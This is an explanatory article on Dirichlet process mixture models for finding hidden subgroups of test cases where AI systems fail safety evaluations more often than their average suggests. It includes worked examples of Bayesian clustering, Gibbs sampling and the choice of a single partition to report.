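# Dirichlet process mixtures for finding hidden subpopulations in AI safety evaluations

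## Test slices, hidden subpopulations and the Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process mixture is a statistical model that sorts units into clusters without fixing the number of clusters beforehand. The units can be patients, schools, galaxies or, in AI safety testing, groups of test cases. The model is Bayesian. It starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probabilities of the possible explanations before anyone looks at the data, and Bayes' rule updates this with the data to give a posterior distribution. Evaluators could use such a model to look for groups of users or requests for which an AI system behaves less safely than its average suggests.

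### What an average can conceal

In a typical safety test, evaluators send a system many test cases, such as requests for dangerous instructions, and count the unsafe responses. The failure rate is the probability that the system gives an unsafe response to a test case of a given kind. Evaluators often report a single failure rate for the whole test.

Suppose testers ask an AI assistant 1,000 questions, 50 in each combination of four languages and five topics, and it gives 40 unsafe answers, a failure rate of 4%. Suppose also that 10 of the 40 came from the 50 medical questions in Swahili, so the rate there is 20%, against 3.2% everywhere else. These questions form a slice, a subset of test cases defined by recorded attributes, and the testers can find the problem by calculating the failure rate for each slice.

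Now suppose that the assistant mostly fails when a user asks on behalf of someone else, and that the data doesn't record which questions these are. There are 50 such questions with 20 failures among them (40%), and the other 950 questions produce the remaining 20 failures (2.1%). The people asking for others are a hidden subpopulation, a group of users or requests that behaves differently but isn't labeled in the data. If their questions are spread evenly, each slice holds two or three of them and all the slices look much alike. No model fitted only to slice totals can then recover the group. If the group is concentrated in certain slices, those slices will resemble one another, and a clustering model can use that similarity.

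Machine learning researchers have studied both versions of the problem. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subpopulation whose expected loss exceeds that of the whole population by more than a set threshold. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) covers data without labels for the hidden groups. Its baseline groups the data by recorded attributes such as a patient's age and sex, as analysts normally do.

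Testers also can't rely on guessing which slice has the highest failure rate. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses to harmful requests in ten languages from 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Of these, 22 failed most often in English, although earlier work had pointed to languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Javanese, as where models were most likely to fail. Across the 16 Grok configurations, the failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

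Slices can also differ in what makes failure more likely. A covariate effect is the change in the log odds of failure when a recorded feature of the test case changes by one unit. The odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. If presenting a request as fiction raises the assistant's failure rate from 3% to 6% in one slice, the odds roughly double and the covariate effect is about 0.72. The same effect would raise the rate from 20% to 34% in another slice. Two slices with equal failure rates may have quite different covariate effects, which can be a sign that they contain different kinds of users or requests.

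### How little a small slice tells

Slicing a test set quickly leaves few examples per slice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems.

If the invented assistant fails on 2 of 50 attempts in some slice, its observed failure rate there is 4%, the same as its overall average. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion in a small sample, runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, so the true failure rate in the slice could be roughly a quarter of the average or more than three times the average.

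The more familiar textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no failures, it shrinks to a single point at zero. Bowyer and colleagues checked such intervals on simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 test cases, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. For 2 failures in 50, the Bayesian interval is 1.2% to 13.5%. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and finely cut slices can easily be smaller than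 that.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a real test of about this size, in which the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the same 75 harmful prompts in six languages. English produced no unsafe responses. Tagalog produced five, Swahili and Bengali eight each, and Hindi and Yoruba fell within that range. The Wilson interval for English reaches up to 4.9%, while Tagalog's runs from 2.9% to 14.7% and Swahili's from 5.5% to 19.7%. These counts are too small to rank the five languages. Pooled, they give 35 unsafe responses in 375 (9.3%), which makes the contrast with English much clearer, even allowing for the fact that translations of one prompt are not independent tests. Pooling requires a decision to treat the five languages as one group, whereas a mixture model tries to learn the grouping from the results.

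### Finite mixtures and the choice of K

A finite mixture model supposes that the whole population is made up of K components. Each component is a distribution with its own parameters, and each has a weight, which is its share of the population. For slices, let yⱼ be the number of failures in the nⱼ test cases of slice j. The model is

P(yⱼ) = η₁ Binomial(yⱼ | nⱼ, θ₁) + … + η_K Binomial(yⱼ | nⱼ, θ_K),

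where θₖ is the failure rate in component k and the weights η₁, …, η_K add up to 1. Malsiner-Walli, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Grün (2026), in *CliPS*, describe the equivalent two-step version: first pick a component at random according to the weights, then generate the observation from it. The data show only the second step, so the analyst has to infer the first.

Suppose 90% of slices have a failure rate of 3% and 10% have a rate of 20%. By Bayes' rule, a slice with 5 failures in 50 has a 20% chance of belonging to the high-failure component. With 6 failures the chance is 67%, and with 7 it is 94%. Assignments near the boundary therefore depend on one or two responses, even when the two rates and the weights are known exactly. In practice, the model must also estimate these values.

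It also needs a value of K. If K is too small, a dangerous group is merged with a safe one. If K is too large, the surplus components describe noise. Fit alone can't determine K, because a larger K can always fit the observed data at least as well. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes the usual practice as fitting several values of K and choosing one with a criterion such as the BIC or AIC, which subtract a penalty for extra parameters from the fit. Two Bayesian alternatives are to give K a prior distribution, or to deliberately fit too many components and let some stay empty. The Dirichlet process assumes infinitely many components.

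### The Dirichlet process

A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution whose draws are themselves distributions. It has two ingredients. The base distribution, G₀, generates the parameters of each new cluster. The concentration parameter, α, is a positive number that governs how readily new clusters open. For the slices, the model is

G ~ DP(α, G₀), θⱼ ~ G, yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ),

where "~" reads "has the distribution". The process generates a random distribution G of failure rates, each slice draws its rate from G, and the rate produces the failures. Every G is discrete, with all its probability on separate values, so several slices can have exactly the same rate. Those ties divide the slices into clusters, and such a division of all observed units is a partition.

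Thomas Ferguson introduced the Dirichlet process in 1973 as a prior for problems where the unknown is a whole distribution. *Mixtures of Dirichlet Processes with Applications to Bayesian Nonparametric Problems* (Antoniak, 1974) extended Ferguson's result to the case needed here, where the observations depend on a parameter drawn from the random distribution.

Statisticians usually describe the process in one of two ways. The first, the Chinese restaurant process, concerns the partition. Customers enter a restaurant one after another and choose tables, where customers stand for units and tables for clusters. When unit i arrives, it joins an existing cluster of size n with probability n/(α + i − 1) and opens a new one with probability α/(α + i − 1). At α = 1 the first four units face these probabilities:

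| Unit | Opens a new cluster | Joins a given cluster of 1 | Joins a given cluster of 2 | Joins a given cluster of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | – | – |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of a partition. All four units share one cluster with probability 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and all four are in separate clusters with probability 1/24. The probability that units 1, 2 and 4 are together and unit 3 is apart is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The probability that units 1, 2 and 3 are together and unit 4 is apart is also 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The order of arrival doesn't affect these probabilities, which matters because slices have no natural order.

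A new unit is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, so the prior favours uneven partitions. With four units and α = 1, the total probability of a split into three and one is 1/3, compared with 1/8 for a split into two and two. This suits a search for a small unusual group beside a large ordinary one, but the preference is built into the prior before any testing. It also depends strongly on α. The probability that all four units share a cluster falls from 84% at α = 0.1 to about 0.3% at α = 10. Once there are test results, the posterior also depends on how well a slice's failures match each cluster. The next section describes the sampling algorithm that takes this match into account.

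The second description, stick-breaking, builds the weights of the components in the whole population. Start with a stick of length 1 and break off a random fraction V₁. That piece is the weight of the first component. Break a fraction V₂ off what remains, and continue without end:

π₁ = V₁, π₂ = (1 − V₁)V₂, π₃ = (1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)V₃, …

Each fraction is drawn independently from the Beta(1, α) distribution, which has mean 1/(1 + α). When α = 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. For example, draws of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25 give weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 and leave 0.15 for all later components. Each component also gets its own parameter, drawn from the base distribution. Sethuraman (1994) gave this construction in *A Constructive Definition of Dirichlet Priors* and proved that the resulting distributions are discrete.

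Miller (2018), in *An elementary derivation of the Chinese restaurant process from Sethuraman's stick-breaking process*, proves that the two descriptions agree. As customers keep arriving, the first table's share of all customers converges to a limit that has the Beta(1, α) distribution, just like V₁. Among the customers at other tables, the second table's share converges in the same way, which gives V₂, and repeating this with the remaining tables gives the later V's.

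The prior on the weights can make one large component likely, which is easy to miss in the seating rule. Lee (2026), in *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures*, points out that a randomly chosen unit belongs to a component holding more than a fraction t of the population with prior probability (1 − t)^α. At α = 1, the unit has an even chance of belonging to a component with more than half the population, so an analyst who picks α = 1 as a neutral default is making a fairly strong assumption.

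### Partial pooling

Clustering also changes the estimate for each slice. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write each unit's parameter as a shared value plus a departure. Complete pooling sets all departures to zero, so every slice gets the overall failure rate. Separate estimation leaves the departures unrestricted, so small slices get erratic estimates. Partial pooling estimates each unit from its own data and from the other units, borrowing more from the others when the unit has little data of its own.

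A simple version represents the evidence from the other slices as 50 extra test cases with 2 failures, a rate of 4%. A slice with 10 failures in 50 then gets an estimate of 12 in 100, or 12%. A slice with 100 failures in 500 has the same observed rate of 20%, but its estimate is 102 in 550, or 18.5%. This makes the estimates for small slices more stable, but it can also hide a small slice that really is dangerous, because every estimate moves towards the same rate.

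In a Dirichlet process mixture, a slice's estimate borrows information mainly from the other slices in its cluster. Suppose three other slices also fail at about 20%. If the four were certain to belong together, their results could be pooled into 40 failures in 200, and the Wilson interval would narrow from 11–33% for one slice to 15–26% for the group. Cluster membership is never certain, so the estimates average over many possible partitions and the real gain in precision is smaller. If a slice is put in the wrong cluster, its estimate moves towards the wrong value.

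Existing evaluation software relies on people to define the groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that partially pools across the test items in each group. Users define the groups, for example by model and task. Pilditch notes that finer groups need more observations, while coarser ones may obscure differences in performance.

### Components and clusters

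A component is one of the distributions in the mixture that describes the population, whether or not the test sampled from it. A cluster is the set of units in the sample that the model assigns to the same component. *Is infinity that far?* (2019) draws this distinction between the subpopulations likely to have generated the data and the non-empty components in a sample. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components, but 20 slices can form at most 20 clusters. The expected number of clusters depends on α and the number of slices.

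The gap between the clusters in a sample and the components in the population can be serious for safety. If a dangerous component makes up 2% of the population of slices and a test covers 20 slices chosen at random, the chance that the test includes no slices from that component is 0.98²⁰, about 67%. The fitted model would then probably have no cluster for the dangerous component, however well it described the slices in the test. *How many data clusters are in the Galaxy data set?* (2021) cites an observation by the statisticians McCullagh and Yang that a data set usually carries little information about the number of clusters in the population, and more about the number in the sample.

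A cluster may also not correspond to any real type of user or request. Lee uses cluster counts and weights to guide further investigation, without assuming that they identify distinct types, and Bi and colleagues caution that a fitted class is not necessarily a distinct population. For example, failure rates might rise smoothly from one slice to the next without forming groups. The model would still sort those slices into clusters, because every draw from a Dirichlet process is discrete.

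## How the model clusters slices by the effects of their covariates

The mixture in the previous section groups slices by failure rate. A model can also cluster them by covariate effects, which separates slices that fail equally often but under different conditions.

Suppose that half the test cases in each of two slices are long conversations. In slice A the assistant fails 5% of the time whether the conversation is long or short. In slice B it fails in 1% of short conversations and 9% of long ones. Both slices have an average failure rate of 5%, so a model of average failure rates alone gives no basis for separating them. But a long conversation has no effect on the log odds of failure in slice A, while in slice B it raises them by about 2.28, from −4.60 to −2.31, which multiplies the odds by almost ten. This difference matters if the share of long conversations in real use differs from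 the share in the test. If 90% of real conversations are long, the assistant still fails 5% of the time in slice A, but it fails 8.2% of the time in slice B.

An average can even hide effects that point in opposite directions. Ferrari (2023) shows this in *hdpGLM* with a toy data set of 2,000 people. An ordinary regression estimates that support for welfare policies rises by 0.29 for each unit of inequality in a person's neighbourhood. A Dirichlet process mixture of regressions finds two clusters, where the effect of inequality is 2.00 in one and −1.52 in the other. The other coefficients are almost the same in both clusters.

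### Three forms of the model

The simplest form, the count model, uses only the number of failures yⱼ in the nⱼ test cases of slice j:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ), θⱼ ~ G, G ~ DP(α, Beta(a, b)).

The count model is the model from the previous section with a beta distribution as its base distribution. A beta distribution covers the values from 0 to 1, and it simplifies the mathematics because a cluster's unknown failure rate can be integrated out exactly. The count model can't distinguish slices A and B. Testers could split each slice into long and short conversations and cluster the four pieces, but each split leaves fewer cases per piece.

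The estimate model works in two stages. Testers first estimate the covariate effect in each slice separately, which gives an estimate bⱼ with a standard error sⱼ. They then cluster the estimates, treating the standard errors as known:

bⱼ ~ Normal(βⱼ, sⱼ²), βⱼ ~ G, G ~ DP(α, Normal(μ₀, σ₀²)).

Here βⱼ is the true effect in slice j, which is the same for all slices in a cluster. Arora and Wagle (2026), in *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, use this form in economics for policies that governments introduce at different times in different places, with effects that may vary by place and period. They show that in a linear regression with normal errors, the clustering can use the estimates and their covariance matrix in place of the original data without losing information.

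That covariance matrix also records correlations between the errors in different estimates. These correlations are common in safety tests, for instance when testers translate the same prompts into every language or compare every slice with the same baseline. The model then needs the full matrix rather than separate standard errors. In Arora and Wagle's design, treating the estimates as independent understated the variance of the overall average effect by a factor of about 3.5.

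Rare failures are a bigger problem for the estimate model. With 200 test cases per slice, half of them long, slice B would typically have 1 failure in short conversations and 9 in long ones. The estimated effect is then 2.28 with a standard error of 1.06, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 4.4. Slice A would typically have 5 failures in short conversations and 5 in long ones, which gives an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 0.65. The two estimates differ by only 1.8 standard errors. If slice B has only 50 test cases, there is a 78% chance that none of its 25 short conversations fail. The usual estimate is then infinite or undefined, so it can't be clustered sensibly.

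The regression model avoids this by clustering and estimating the effects together. For test case i in slice j, with covariates xᵢⱼ,

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ), log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = xᵢⱼ′βⱼ, βⱼ ~ G, G ~ DP(α, Normal(0, Σ)).

The vector βⱼ contains an intercept, which sets the slice's baseline log odds of failure, and one coefficient for each covariate. Slices in the same cluster have the same βⱼ, so the model estimates it from all their cases. The base distribution and the other slices in the cluster keep the estimate finite even when a slice has no failures in short conversations.

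*Clustering and Meta-Analysis Using a Mixture of Dependent Linear Tail-Free Priors* (Flores and Müller, 2024) presents a model of this kind for medical studies. Its logistic regressions describe how the time until a patient's cancer progresses depends on features such as tumour type and treatment. An earlier version gave all the studies the same coefficients, which Flores and Müller considered too rigid for such varied studies. In the new model, only studies in the same cluster share coefficients. Each study also has its own random shift, so studies that share coefficients can still have different baselines.

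If slices in a cluster must share the intercept as well as the covariate effects, two slices in which long conversations have the same effect on failures may end up in separate clusters just because one has a higher overall failure rate. To group slices by covariate effects alone, an evaluator can give each slice its own intercept and apply the Dirichlet process only to the other coefficients.

### Groups that cut across slices

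All three forms above cluster whole slices, so every test case in a slice goes to the same cluster. Only a model that assigns individual cases to clusters can isolate a hidden subpopulation spread over many slices, such as people who ask questions on behalf of someone else.

Ferrari (2020), in *Modeling Context-Dependent Latent Effect Heterogeneity*, proposed such a model, called hdpGLM, and later released it as a package for the statistical language R. For yes-or-no outcomes it is

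Zᵢ ~ π, yᵢ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢ), log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = xᵢ′β_Zᵢ,

where π contains the stick-breaking weights and Zᵢ is the cluster of case i. Each cluster k draws its own coefficient vector βₖ from a normal base distribution. Two people who ask medical questions in Swahili can therefore belong to different clusters, and one cluster can contain people from every language and topic.

The model can assign individual cases to groups, but the data may not contain enough information to do it. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 questions fail 40% of the time and the other 950 fail 2.1% of the time. If the testers ask each question once and record no covariates, a question whose group is unknown has a 4% chance of failing, the same as if all 1,000 questions failed 4% of the time. The data are equally probable under both explanations, so no amount of computing can choose between them.

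One yes-or-no covariate doesn't help the model find hidden groups, because it gives only two failure rates, and a single logistic regression with an intercept and one effect can match any two rates. With several covariates, or a numerical one such as conversation length, a mixture of regressions usually predicts a pattern that no single logistic regression can match. hdpGLM can use that mismatch to separate groups, but a mismatch also appears when there is only one group and the true relationship isn't logistic.

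Repeated attempts are much more informative. If the testers ask every question twice, the hidden group should produce about 8.4 questions that fail both times, compared with about 1.6 if all questions failed independently at 4%. Two attempts can therefore show that questions differ, but they can't determine both failure rates and the size of the group, because those are three unknowns and the results give only two independent frequencies. Estimating all three takes at least three attempts per question. Testers could then fit the count model with questions, instead of slices, as its units. The 2023 version of hdpGLM accepts only binary and continuous outcomes, so it would treat three attempts at one question as separate cases and could put them in different clusters.

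The hierarchical version of hdpGLM models slices and cases together. It clusters individuals within each context, such as a school or country, and estimates how the covariate effects in those clusters depend on features of the context. In a safety test, the contexts could be languages and the feature could be the amount of training text in each.

A different approach clusters whole populations while allowing each one to be a mixture. *The semi-hierarchical Dirichlet Process and its application to clustering homogeneous distributions* (Beraha, Guglielmi and Quintana, 2021) describes a serious flaw in an earlier version, the nested Dirichlet process. If two populations share even one component, that model treats their whole distributions as identical. Suppose users in two languages are mostly alike, but one language also has a small group for whom the assistant is unsafe. The model would merge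 the languages because of the ordinary users they share, and the difference would be lost. The semi-hierarchical process allows populations to share some components and still differ.

### A clustering worked by hand

The count model is simple enough to show how the data and the prior combine. Wade and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, write the posterior probability of a partition as proportional to its prior probability times a factor for each cluster. That factor is the probability of the cluster's data, averaged over the base distribution of its parameters.

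With a uniform base distribution, Beta(1, 1), a cluster with Y failures in N attempts has the factor

m(N, Y) = ∫ θ^Y (1 − θ)^(N−Y) dθ = Y! (N − Y)! / (N + 1)!.

This leaves out the number of ways to arrange the failures within each slice, which is the same for every partition and cancels. Under the Dirichlet process, a partition of J slices into k clusters of sizes n₁, …, nₖ has prior probability

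α^k (n₁ − 1)! … (nₖ − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + J − 1)].

Take six slices with 50 attempts each, and let α = 1. Slices 1 to 6 have 1, 2, 1, 2, 9 and 8 failures. One explanation is that they all have the same failure rate, with 23 failures in 300 attempts. Another is that slices 5 and 6 form their own cluster, with 17 failures in 100, while the other four have 6 in 200. The Bayes factor measures how much better the split predicts the data:

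m(200, 6) × m(100, 17) / m(300, 23) ≈ 415.

The single cluster has a prior probability of 5!/6! = 1/6 and the split has 3! × 1!/6! = 1/120, so the prior odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the single cluster. The posterior odds are therefore 415/20, or about 21 to 1, in favour of the split.

The prior penalty of 1/20 is partly due to the number of pairs that could have stood out. There are 15 ways to separate two slices from the other four, and together they have a prior probability of 1/8, not far below the 1/6 for a single cluster. The prior treats all 15 as equally likely, so the split that separates slices 5 and 6 gets only 1/15 of that 1/8.

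With less data the result reverses. Suppose each slice has only 20 attempts, with 0, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 3 failures. The two clusters now have observed failure rates of 2.5% and 17.5%, almost the same as before (3% and 17%). But the Bayes factor is about 6.5, too small to outweigh the prior penalty on the split, so the single cluster is about three times as probable as the split. Moving only slice 5 to its own cluster is about as probable as moving slices 5 and 6 together, so the data barely indicate whether slice 6 belongs with slice 5 or with the other four.

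The base distribution affects these results too. Under a uniform distribution, a failure rate of 90% is as plausible as one of 3%, which is unrealistic for most AI assistants. With Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, the Bayes factor in the larger test rises from 415 to about 1,220, and the odds in favour of the split rise from 21 to about 61. In the smaller test, the Bayes factor rises from 6.5 to 18, which makes the split and the single cluster almost equally probable. Evaluators with small slices should therefore report results for more than one base distribution.

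These odds compare only two partitions at a time. A computer can check all 203 possible partitions of six slices, but 20 slices have about 52 trillion. For problems of that size, statisticians sample partitions instead of listing them.

### One cycle of Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling starts from some partition and repeatedly revises it, one unit at a time. Over many cycles, the sampler visits partitions in proportion to their posterior probability. In the version that Arora and Wagle use, the sampler first removes a unit from its cluster, deleting the cluster if it is now empty. It then gives a weight to every remaining cluster and to a new one, and draws the unit's cluster at random according to those weights.

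An existing cluster's weight is the number of units in it times the probability that it would produce the removed unit's data. A new cluster's weight is α times that probability averaged over the base distribution. The unit count and α come from the Chinese restaurant process, and the probabilities adjust for how well each cluster fits the removed unit's data.

Suppose the sampler has reached the split of the larger test, with slices 1 to 4 in one cluster and slices 5 and 6 in the other, and it removes slice 6, which had 8 failures in 50:

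| Option for slice 6 | Slices there, or α | Probability of 8 failures in 50 | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join slices 1–4 | 4 | 0.0012 | 0.0048 | 4% |
| Join slice 5 | 1 | 0.1021 | 0.1021 | 81% |
| Open a new cluster | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 | 15% |

Slice 6 has a higher prior probability of joining slices 1 to 4 because their cluster is larger. But those slices had only 6 failures in 200 attempts, so slice 6's 8 failures in 50 would be very surprising from that cluster. Slice 6 therefore most likely rejoins slice 5.

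The sampler does the same for each of the other slices, always using the latest partition. It can then draw a failure rate for every cluster. If the clusters are still slices 1 to 4 and slices 5 and 6, their rates come from Beta(7, 195) and Beta(18, 84), with means of 3.5% and 17.6%. That completes one cycle. The analyst discards the early cycles, which still depend on the starting point, and keeps the rest as the sample.

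Logistic regression coefficients don't integrate out so neatly, so hdpGLM includes them in the sampling. It begins with all cases in one cluster. In each cycle it does the following:

1. It draws new coefficients for every occupied cluster by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior density to make long but plausible moves. Empty clusters get coefficients from the base distribution.
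2. It assigns each case to cluster k with probability proportional to the weight of k times the probability of that case's outcome under the coefficients of k.
3. It updates the stick-breaking weights, using the number of cases now in each cluster.

A computer can't store infinitely many components, so hdpGLM sets an upper limit, 100 by default. Ferrari advises users to check how many clusters the sampler has occupied and to raise the limit if that number gets close to it. The default α is 1, which is not a neutral choice, as the previous section explained.

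Running time can be a constraint when the model is fitted to individual cases. In Ferrari's tests with 5,000 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and 5 covariates, 500 cycles took 202 seconds. At that speed, 10,000 cycles would take a little over an hour, and an analyst comparing several priors has to repeat the run for each one.

Even a long run of the sampler can give poor results. Liverani, Hastie and colleagues (2013), in *PReMiuM*, warn that samplers which reassign one unit at a time, while holding the others fixed, often explore the possible partitions slowly. To divide a large cluster, such a sampler may have to pass through several improbable partitions, so it can stay near its starting point for a long time. A simple check is to start several runs from different partitions and compare the results.

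### Label switching and the posterior similarity matrix

The sampler numbers its clusters arbitrarily. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) give the example of three units labelled 1, 1, 2 in one draw and 2, 2, 1 in another, which is the same partition. If the labels switch during a run, averages for "cluster 1" mix different groups. In the six-slice example, the cluster with a failure rate of about 3.5% might have label 1 in half of the draws and label 2 in the other half. Averaging by label would then give a failure rate of about 10.6% for both clusters and hide the difference between them.

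One remedy is to renumber the clusters in every draw, for instance from lowest to highest failure rate. Malsiner-Walli and colleagues point out that a simple ordering fails when some clusters differ in one parameter and others in another. Slices A and B, for example, have the same average failure rate, so ordering by rate would number them arbitrarily, while ordering by the effect of long conversations would work. In CliPS, Malsiner-Walli and colleagues instead look for groups among the sampled parameter values. If those groups overlap heavily, the clusters may not be distinct.

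Another remedy is to ask only questions whose answers don't depend on labels, such as how often two units share a cluster. The posterior similarity matrix contains this probability for every pair of units, and the analyst estimates it from the share of draws in which the pair is together. For the six slices with 50 attempts each, adding up all 203 partitions gives the exact values:

| Slice (failures) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
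|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2 (2) | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 3 (1) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 4 (2) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 (9) | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 (8) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1 |

The split between slices 1–4 and slices 5–6 has a posterior probability of 61%. It is favored over the single cluster by 21 to 1, but the single cluster has a probability of only 3%, and most of the rest belongs to partitions with three or more clusters. One of these, which keeps slices 1–4 together but puts slices 5 and 6 in separate clusters, has a probability of 12%. An evaluator can be fairly confident that slices 5 and 6 differ from the others, but less confident that they have the same failure rate as each other.

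Two slices can have a high value in the matrix even when there is little data on them. In the test with 20 attempts per slice, the single cluster gains probability mainly because the data are weak, which raises the similarity between the safe slices and the dangerous ones. Evaluators should read the matrix together with each slice's sample size.

### Choosing one partition

A report usually needs a single list of clusters. With many units, the most probable partition may be a poor choice, because it may have only a tiny probability and may not resemble the other probable partitions. Wade and Ghahramani note that in many applications the sampler never visits any partition more than once, so counting visits can't identify the most probable one.

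The usual alternative is to define a loss, which measures how far a reported partition is from the true one, and to choose the partition with the smallest expected loss over the posterior. Binder's loss counts the pairs on which two partitions disagree, meaning that one puts the pair together and the other keeps it apart. If pᵢⱼ is the entry for units i and j in the similarity matrix, the expected loss of a candidate partition is

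Σ |1(i and j are together in the candidate) − pᵢⱼ|,

where the sum includes each pair once and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the six slices, the split has an expected loss of about 1.5 of the 15 pairs. Putting all the slices in one cluster has an expected loss of about 8.3. No partition does better than the split here, because it keeps together exactly those pairs with a similarity above one half.

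Binder's loss can also weight the two kinds of mistake differently. This could be useful in safety testing, where merging a dangerous slice with safe ones may be worse than separating two slices that belong together. Evaluators should base the weights on the consequences of each mistake and choose them before looking at the results, because the ratio between the weights can change the number of clusters considerably.

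Wade and Ghahramani recommend a different loss, the variation of information. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain one is about the cluster of a randomly chosen unit. For two partitions c and d,

VI(c, d) = H(c) + H(d) − 2I(c, d),

where H(c) and H(d) are their entropies and I(c, d) is the information they share. The distance is zero if the partitions are the same, and it grows as knowing a unit's cluster in one partition becomes less helpful for predicting its cluster in the other.

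Binder's loss penalizes splitting off a small cluster less, relative to merging clusters, than the variation of information does. Suppose the true clusters are slices 1–4 and slices 5–6. Separating slices 5 and 6 gets 1 pair wrong, and merging all six slices gets 8 wrong, so Binder's loss is eight times as large for the merger. The variation of information is 0.33 bits for the separation and 0.92 bits for the merger, a ratio of less than three.

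The choice of summary method can greatly change the number of clusters found. Chaumeny and colleagues fitted Dirichlet process mixtures to 50 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 observations from four overlapping components. The sampled partitions often had more than four clusters, but the partition chosen using the variation of information had exactly four in every data set. Binder's loss tended to add small clusters where the components overlapped. In one data set, another summary method produced 161 clusters. An evaluator could easily mistake these extra clusters for hidden subpopulations, so the summary method belongs in the report along with the model and priors.

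The variation of information has the opposite risk, because it tends to remove small clusters and a rare but dangerous group may be one of them. Evaluators can check for this in the similarity matrix, which still shows a small set of units with high similarity to one another and low similarity to the rest.

Whichever loss they use, evaluators also need to show how uncertain the chosen partition is. Wade and Ghahramani do this with a credible ball, which contains the partitions closest to the chosen one and is just large enough to hold 95% of the posterior probability. The partitions at its edge show how different the clusters could reasonably be. In Wade and Ghahramani's comparisons, the similarity matrix made the clustering look more certain than the credible ball did.

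The next section discusses whether the number of clusters approaches the number of components in the population as the data grow.

### Clustering by covariates or by effects

Some Dirichlet process models group cases by their recorded attributes as well as their outcomes. The best-known example is profile regression, which Liverani and colleagues implemented in the R package PReMiuM. *A comparative review of variable selection techniques* (2015) describes its two parts, a mixture model for the covariates and a regression for the outcome. For case i in cluster c, the combined probability is

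P(xᵢ, yᵢ | Zᵢ = c) = P(xᵢ | φ_c) × P(yᵢ | θ_c, wᵢ).

φ_c describes the typical covariate profile in cluster c, such as the share of its cases that are in Swahili or about medicine. For a yes-or-no outcome, the log odds of failure are θ_c + wᵢ′β, where θ_c is the cluster's own intercept. The adjustment variables in wᵢ have the same effect in every cluster. As *Bayesian profile regression for clustering analysis involving a longitudinal response* (2021) explains, they may help to predict the outcome, but they don't directly contribute to the clustering. Given the cluster and the adjustment variables, a case's covariate profile provides no further information about its outcome.

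PReMiuM therefore finds clusters with characteristic profiles and failure rates, while hdpGLM finds clusters with different regression coefficients. Ferrari considers the packages complementary. PReMiuM applies the Dirichlet process only to the intercept of the outcome regression, whereas hdpGLM also applies it to the other coefficients.

Profile regression could put slice B's short conversations in a cluster that fails 1% of the time and its long conversations in another that fails 9% of the time, so the effect of conversation length would appear as a difference between clusters. hdpGLM could instead put all of slice B in one cluster with a covariate effect of 2.28. That cluster could also include cases from other slices where conversation length has the same effect, even if they had no recorded attributes in common with slice B.

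Covariates can also outweigh the outcome in deciding which cluster a case belongs to. Suppose one cluster fails 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, so a failure favours the first cluster by 20 to 1. Each case also has 20 yes-or-no attributes, each present in 60% of the first cluster's cases and 40% of the second's, so each attribute changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. If 14 of them point to the second cluster and 6 to the first, together they favour the second by 1.5⁸, or about 26 to 1. This outweighs the failure, even though each attribute is weak evidence on its own. Covariates can outweigh a non-failure more easily, because it changes the odds by a factor of only about 1.6.

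*Outcome identification in electronic health records* (Zeldow, Flory and colleagues, 2018) reports that when a model clusters many covariates together with outcomes, the clusters form mainly around similar covariates. The model also produces many clusters with few observations in each. In a safety test, these clusters might be ordinary combinations of language, topic and writing style with no connection to unsafe behaviour. PReMiuM can reduce the problem by selecting the covariates that distinguish the clusters, but it doesn't fully solve it, since a covariate can separate groups of users very well and still have nothing to do with failure.

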